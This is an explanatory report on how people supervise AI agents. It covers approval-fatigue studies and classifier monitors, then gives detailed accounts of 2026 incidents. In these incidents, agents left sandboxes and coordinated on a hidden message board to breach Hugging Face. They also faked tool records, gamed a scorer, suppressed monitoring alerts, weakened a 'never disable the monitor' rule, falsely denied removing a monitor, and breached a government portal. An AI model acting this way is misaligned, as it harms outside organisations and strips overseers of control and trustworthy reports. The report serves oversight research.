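Analysts also have to make these judgements in large numbers, and most alerts are harmless because real attacks are rare. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centres. Many of the alarms that these analysts dismissed were technically correct. The software had detected what it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation within the organisation. The four radiologists' logins trigger alarms of this kind, and an analyst needs to know about the conference to dismiss them. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of such alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may therefore dismiss a real attack.

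Security analysts seem fairly careful when they choose what to ask an AI. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to an AI assistant over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and other technical data, or wording their reports. They used the answers to build context and made the important decisions themselves. But these analysts already had a question in mind when they turned to the assistant. An agent with an open-ended objective investigates first, and the analyst then has to decide whether to question its conclusion.

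### What a 97% approval rate shows

The best data on how people supervise current agents comes from Claude Code. In its usual manual mode, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate was 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

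Reviewers who approve nearly every request may still be checking carefully. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, but so does a careless reviewer who rejects one in 1,000 at random. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the dangerous command in only 143 cases (13.6%). An automated classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

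Fatigue explains only part of this poor result, because the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%. They may not have read the requests, or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason for them.

The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. A company that kept both checks would get little extra safety from the human one, at least if its staff behaved like the testers.

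People might take more care with their own systems than with a stranger's test environment. Anthropic also sells the product and had a reason to want fewer interruptions. But the effect is very large, and a hospital would need good evidence before assuming its own analysts do much better.

Many users were already avoiding the approval requests. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Some of this may reflect preference rather than fatigue. Anthropic found that experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more, and suggested that some may have been adjusting the product to suit them, since the default settings required approval for each action.

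### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Code review provides evidence of how people supervise AI agents over months instead of a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Meanwhile, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell.

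Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because the reviewers approved more while commenting less. But approving a change usually takes fewer comments than criticising it, so the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study didn't measure code quality directly, so it doesn't show that reviewers were wrong to become more lenient towards agents.

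Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to get their own work done at the same time, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they delegate more, they practise the underlying work less and become less able to recognise mistakes.

Reviewer fatigue could also create a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will produce more of them, making the next reviewer less likely to look closely. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, in this case by exploiting reviewers' inattention.

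Much of the evidence on fading skills comes from chatbots and older automation, and the paper presents no experiment showing that the feedback loop occurs. The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its response is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The argument is strongest on the immediate problem of attention, where Anthropic's experiment supports it.

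### Should people stop approving each action?

Some security specialists conclude that step-by-step approval is the wrong control. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference in August, points out that companies will soon run thousands of agents. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* proposes that people set the policy, such as which systems are off limits, and that software check each action against it. The essay also cites research by DORA, a group that studies software delivery. That research found that approval by outside review boards slowed changes without making systems more stable.

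In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a dangerous action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over the approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August.

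Data from real use also favours the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomised, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

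The classifier's mistakes are a bigger concern for open-ended objectives. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's instructions as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Keep intruders out" is an even vaguer instruction, and a classifier could treat it as permission to lock out legitimate users, such as radiology staff.

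A person therefore still has to decide what the broad aim permits and handle cases the rules don't cover. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure personally. But this recreates Bainbridge's problem, because the person sees only the rare, difficult cases. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that people have effective control. They would expand what an agent may do only where the evidence supports it, including evidence that people can still control the agent.

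There is a convincing case for using enforced limits and automated checks for routine actions, because people who get used to clicking "yes" may also do so on the request that matters. This supports the hospital's approval tiers, which reserve personal approval for actions such as shutting down a ward's network. Approvers also need enough time and information to make a real decision.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

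The best-supported way to improve supervision is to ask people for fewer approvals. Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, about three times the share they caught after 50 requests. Even 17% is low, so asking less often will not be enough. What people review also matters. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which shows that they engage with plans. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* takes this as a sign that people are good at judging plans, but a user may reject a plan because they wanted a different feature, and nobody has reported how many dangerous plans users approve. A hospital, for example, could have its security analyst approve the whole proposed response to an incident instead of a dozen separate steps, and then test whether the analyst notices a bad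 response.

Planted test cases are the best way to find out how well people supervise these systems. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a missed one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Suppose that over a month the security lead plants 20 requests that the analyst should refuse. An analyst who catches 90% of bad requests has only about a 4% chance of catching 15 or fewer, so a score of 15 would be good reason to check her workload and how requests reach her. There is little evidence yet that such tests make people more careful with real requests from agents. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling its analysts that some requests are tests and using the results to improve the system instead of punishing the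 analysts.

The evidence for clearer summaries is weaker. A summary that puts the four locks next to the staff travel calendar would probably help, because it gives the analyst the fact they need. A fluent explanation of why the agent locked the accounts could make the analyst's judgment worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased misplaced trust, and they recommend that people record their own view before they see the system's. The analyst could check the raw logins and write down "attack" or "harmless" before opening the agent's conclusion. This takes time, so it makes sense only for serious cases, and people tend to dislike systems that make them do it.

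Limiting the number of agents per person has the least direct evidence. The right limit depends on how often the agents need help and how long each case takes. Suppose each agent needs help once in an eight-hour shift, and the analyst takes 15 minutes to understand and settle each case. Bainbridge's operators took at least about that long just to get a feel for the plant. With ten agents, the analyst is busy for 150 of 480 minutes, so a new request has roughly a 31% chance of arriving while she is dealing with another. With 20 agents, the chance is about 63%. A real attack would be worse, because many agents would need her at once. The hospital should therefore set its limit by running a drill in which several agents raise alarms within a few minutes of each other, and counting how many the analyst can handle properly.

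## Why did OpenAI's monitoring not stop its agents before they breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox, communicated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen early signs of trouble in late May, and responders had investigated two security alerts before the breach. But the leaders who handled the second alert did not know what the earlier observers had seen.

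### The ExploitGym evaluation

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and names one vulnerability in it. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions told agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

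The goal was narrow and the rule was explicit, but each agent chose its own steps, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, intending each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

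OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Its products block many hacking requests, so a test with the blocks in place would have measured the blocks as well as the model's ability. The agents also ran without the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that normally reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI tested the harness and instructions its customers get and found that they could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

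The company also had AI monitors that read reasoning traces, but it did not run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This omission is harder to justify than the others because a monitor that only reads traces does not limit what the model can do, so OpenAI could have used one without spoiling the measurement.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

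On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said what it did with this information.

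Training continued through June, and the model behind most of the breach was in training while the message board and the internet access were available. So a response in late May might have changed what the model learned, as well as closing the gap.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and linked it to the message board. The test covered only an assigned target, and no task required agents to contact one another, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were supposed to act like hackers, and that the alert showed the test was working. Agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service on 26 June, but responders did not find evidence of this until July.

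Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version running. The response to the software flaw was quick and competent, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which the rebuild happened to erase, or understand how much the agents had been cooperating. They closed the route that agents had used but did not address the fact that many agents were working together to find such routes.

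Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the decision to resume them probably mattered more than the one on 27 June. The first of the agents that METR later studied started at around 21:00 UTC. By 00:06 on 8 July, an agent had reached the internet through another route. Agents had a new message board by the end of that day. OpenAI's published record shows no alert from then until 19 July.

The first break-in at Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

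OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

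| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices the message board (about 26 May) | First break-in at Hugging Face (11 July) | About 46 days |
| Alert that did not stop the run (27 June) | First break-in | 14 days |
| Security response to the outage (5 July) | First break-in | 6 days |
| Evaluations resume (7 July) | First break-in | About 4 days |
| First break-in | OpenAI's next alert (19 July) | 8 days 7 hours |
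| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI makes the connection (20 July) | 4 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

After the June alert, OpenAI had two weeks to decide to stop the agents and then do it, which is enough time even for a very slow organisation. After the agents regained internet access on 8 July, it still had about 76 hours to stop them.

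The breach came from runs that started in July, so stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI would also have had to ask why its agents were cooperating, and not resume the tests until it could stop the cooperation.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the break-in began on a Saturday. OpenAI has not said whether staffing affected its decisions. A full shutdown took much longer than the first stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

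### Why the agents kept going

For 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Many of these tasks may have no solution. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the named vulnerability. Models left only 22% unsolved, perhaps because they captured some flags by other means. An agent stuck on an impossible task had no accepted way to say so and finish. Agents joined the message board more often when they could reason for longer, and OpenAI had let some of them reason far longer than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability.

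Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, or 58%, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

The agents had little to gain from breaching Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

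Agents often recognised in their reasoning traces that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted in its trace that breaking into outside systems went beyond the task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. According to OpenAI, another paused over causing unauthorised harm, but took it as permission when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

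Agents asked each other for approval on other occasions too. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked other agents on the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. So at least some agents would accept a veto during an attack, but nobody at OpenAI was watching the board to issue one.

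No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a simple reporting channel with little effort, but there is no evidence yet that agents in this state would use it.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. They focused much more on deceiving the automated scorer, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of tool actions. The false records that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. A monitor that relied only on the recorded actions could therefore have been wrong about what an agent did. The agents were much more candid in their reasoning, so a monitor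 that read it would probably have noticed the attack.

OpenAI's review of earlier training runs helps explain why the behaviour was so common. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Other agents were also rewarded after they looked for ways around missing tools or connections. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company had not meant to set impossible tasks, but at that scale it struggled to ensure that every task could be solved as intended.

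### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing that the attack came from another organization's test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. This system identified the intrusion by combining several signals.

Hugging Face could have recognised the attack sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's report of 27 July, explains that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack. Nobody raised the alerts to the right severity, so the company did not see the full picture while the attack was developing. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for heads of security, similarly writes in an article for the training institute SANS that the agents' early probes each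 looked too minor to escalate. Like OpenAI, though to a lesser degree, Hugging Face had useful evidence in several places that nobody put together in time.

The speed of the attack made monitoring harder. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. At three minutes per action, one person would need about 880 hours to review them all. On 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

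The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first break-in, when the security team had already cut off the attacker's network access. OpenAI's next alert came six days later. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure and changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

The attack had already slowed by then, for reasons nobody has explained publicly. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including many of those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced far more of them during the final day and a half.

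### How the three accounts differ

| Account | Evidence | Main emphasis | Outside its scope or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own logs, transcripts and staff, with the security company CrowdStrike checking key findings | Impossible tasks, persistence, agents influencing one another, and weak escalation | Its review of decisions before the breach was unfinished |
| Wijk and colleagues | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | The agents' reasoning and cooperation | OpenAI's safeguards, its response, the training, and events after 13 July |
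| Hugging Face | Logs of its own systems | The speed of the attack and ordinary weaknesses in its defences | What happened inside OpenAI |

The accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer was a stronger motive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are uncertain because the two motives overlapped and an AI model classified the cases. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, which is consistent with either motive.

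The two companies' accounts also seem to differ on the damage. According to SANS, Hugging Face found that the attackers took no user data. OpenAI reported that an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file of test material from a user's account. Hugging Face may have counted this file among the five datasets, but the public accounts do not show whether it did.

METR's involvement gives outsiders good reason to trust the description of how the agents behaved. The investigators took no payment and saw unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. But they had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations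 from reasoning traces.

The larger limitation is that their remit excluded OpenAI's monitoring and response, so they did not investigate who saw the warnings in May and June, why the run continued, or why the evaluations resumed. They also published without having seen OpenAI's report. All public information about those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

Soon after the breach, on 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, a month after Hugging Face's.

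That report calls the breach an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is only partly convincing. The scale of the attack was new, but OpenAI had already seen impossible tasks, improvised message boards and forbidden internet access together in May, and agents set up a new board within about a day of the July restart.

### Which failure mattered most?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI did not detect the attack. This fits the days from 8 to 11 July, when OpenAI had no monitor reading the traces that openly discussed it. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged staff in time. But the June alert was correct, and staff let the run continue. Unless their habits had changed, they could have responded the same way to a correct alert on 9 July.

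Faulty training incentives explain why so many agents behaved alike and why an impossible task led to an attack instead of a failed test, but they don't explain why people failed to intervene. Developers monitor agents partly to catch unwanted behavior that training may have taught them, and OpenAI found much of this problem only when it reviewed old runs after the breach.

Weak isolation is a stronger explanation, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without reaching the outside world. OpenAI had relied on a shared service to be both useful to agents and secure against them. It repaired the service on 5 July, but agents found another way out within hours of the restart. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation environment's access to the service, and it later removed the service from that environment. Blocking access two weeks earlier would have taken away both the message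 board and the agents' main way out.

The leaders had little reason to take that step on 5 July, because they thought the problem was a flaw in one piece of software. An internal team and the June responders already knew that separate agents were cooperating through the service, a fact that would have changed the leaders' diagnosis. Failed escalation therefore best explains why the monitoring did not stop the agents, even though weak isolation made the breach possible. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, and OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed.

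The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time, among the many odd things that agents do in hacking tests. Even if leaders had known everything, they might still have restarted too soon. OpenAI has since written rules on when staff must pause a run, but it was still reviewing the earlier decisions when it published its report.

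## How did agents overstep their authority in the other incidents of 2026?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In several of the year's other incidents, the agent had a reason, usually a bad one, for treating its action as allowed. Some agents mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Others interpreted an ordinary instruction so broadly that it seemed to let them weaken their own monitoring. A few worked around a restriction or took actions that affected strangers, though their task required neither.

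### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model.

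In every run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic also had not limited where the models could look for the flag, so a model that reached the internet broke no written rule.

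Anthropic moved quickly once it began the review on 23 July. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day, identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unseen for about three months.

The review also missed a case because the AI agent it relied on to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This gives some support to Raftari's argument that an agent needs an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic found the runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the case prompted it to search 481 million transcripts.

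Google and Meta also had incidents. Raftari's comparison covers Google's. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, was accidentally connected to the internet.

### One model stopped and two went on

The models in Anthropic's three July cases responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. It assumed that the company was still a permitted target.

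Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get into its database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that such an upload would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered.

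An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Later it noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the model that stopped was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic later reran the research model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The company also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It had based that view largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

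The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion after about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly failed to do so during the task.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than how it acted. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. With added signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. The model stopped trying the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even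 then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Anthropic inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how recently the model had seen it. The message worked well, but only for a short time.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

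The replays started close to harmful actions, with the model's earlier misconduct still visible to it, so an agent that has done nothing wrong may follow a reminder for longer. Even so, the result is another reason to enforce the scope outside the agent. A monitor who sends a correction should also check a few steps later whether the agent is still following it.

An analyst who suspects a mistake can ask the agent about it, but the answers are poor evidence that it is safe to let the run continue. Anthropic paused the transcript and questioned Mythos 5. Its replies included an admission that its actions might affect real systems 27% of the time when the question came as a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

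The same reasoning can mislead an AI monitor. When Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents, live monitors that can block an action caught this behaviour reliably. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a monitor that read reasoning traces afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the trace that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

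Anthropic has since added tests with misconfigured exercises and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards, among other changes described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic investigated its own models and relied heavily on AI to classify their replies. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

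### Instructions stretched to cover the monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work inside the company weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Nobody had set these agents a hacking task, and their instructions were fairly precise.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) dates the first case to 3 October. A researcher asked an agent to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent was not allowed to post in Slack while it searched. Zorz (2026) describes what followed in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. When the monitor stalled, the agent first concluded that the rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then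 reversed its decision and ordered the second to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The first agent told the researcher only, and truthfully, that it had sent no messages.

OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. A user had asked an agent to copy part of a reference program without changing the existing tools, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference program had no monitor, so both agents took the phrase as permission to remove it. They also reversed an automatic check so that it required the monitor to be absent. The agent reported that the work was complete and, when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, falsely said it had not.

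In both cases, the agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay on, so they did not act out of ignorance. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish the job, but the company admits it has no satisfying explanation yet. Over-persistence would explain the suppressed alerts better than the false denial, which did nothing to complete the migration. OpenAI plans to compare matched tasks and examine the models' internal activity to learn whether they tend to evade this kind of monitoring specifically.

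The second case shows how a prohibition can weaken as agents pass work along, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues had described in theory. Replacing "never disable the monitor" with "as appropriate" turns a clear rule into one that is almost entirely open to interpretation. An operator can avoid this by passing safety rules to every subagent word for word, or by not letting any agent change the monitor.

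Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. Zorz also reports several other cases in which an agent that was itself monitored launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off. OpenAI has told the AI reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety case for each category of work and to end any work that lacks an adequate one.

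The first case shows a gap in the hospital's record. The record forbids the agent to change its own permissions and logs, but the agent could obey this rule and still stop alerts from reaching the analyst. Suppose the radiology department complains about messages at night, and somebody tells the agent not to disturb staff before seven. The agent could take "staff" to include the analyst and hold the alerts until then. The record should therefore also forbid changes to the alerts and to the list of people who receive them.

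### Work that spilled onto government websites

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards breached an Australian government portal. OpenAI had given it the broad aim of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

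The research aim gave the agent a reason to want better data but no authority to take data that the government had not published, and the agent's first failure should have made that clear. A person doing the same research would normally have asked for access or used the public figures. Unusually detailed spending figures look like good research, so the theft would also have been hard to spot from the finished report.

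| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has documented the incident, after a review of past runs | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Its security team sees the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Its security team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

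OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify the agency, and it knew of the breach for more than a third of that time. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public, which was checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government also took more than a week to get the warning to people who could act on it. It has since set up a taskforce and carried out a rapid review.

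In an incident in Philadelphia on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

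The form was open to anyone, so Claude Haiku 4.5 could submit it without hacking anything. The model wrongly treated a live police service as practice material, and the assignment made this mistake more likely by letting it choose both the task and when to stop. A rule against submitting anything to an outside site would have prevented it. A completed but unsent form would have been an equally good example.

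Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the false tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm to the investigation. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police still called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

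### The AI Security Institute's July test

AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. From 25 to 28 July, it tested how well several models could break into a simulated network, with the safeguards that normally block hacking switched off. According to OpenAI, whose model took part, AISI's instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. The instructions did not explain what the agents could do with their internet access, and AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause.

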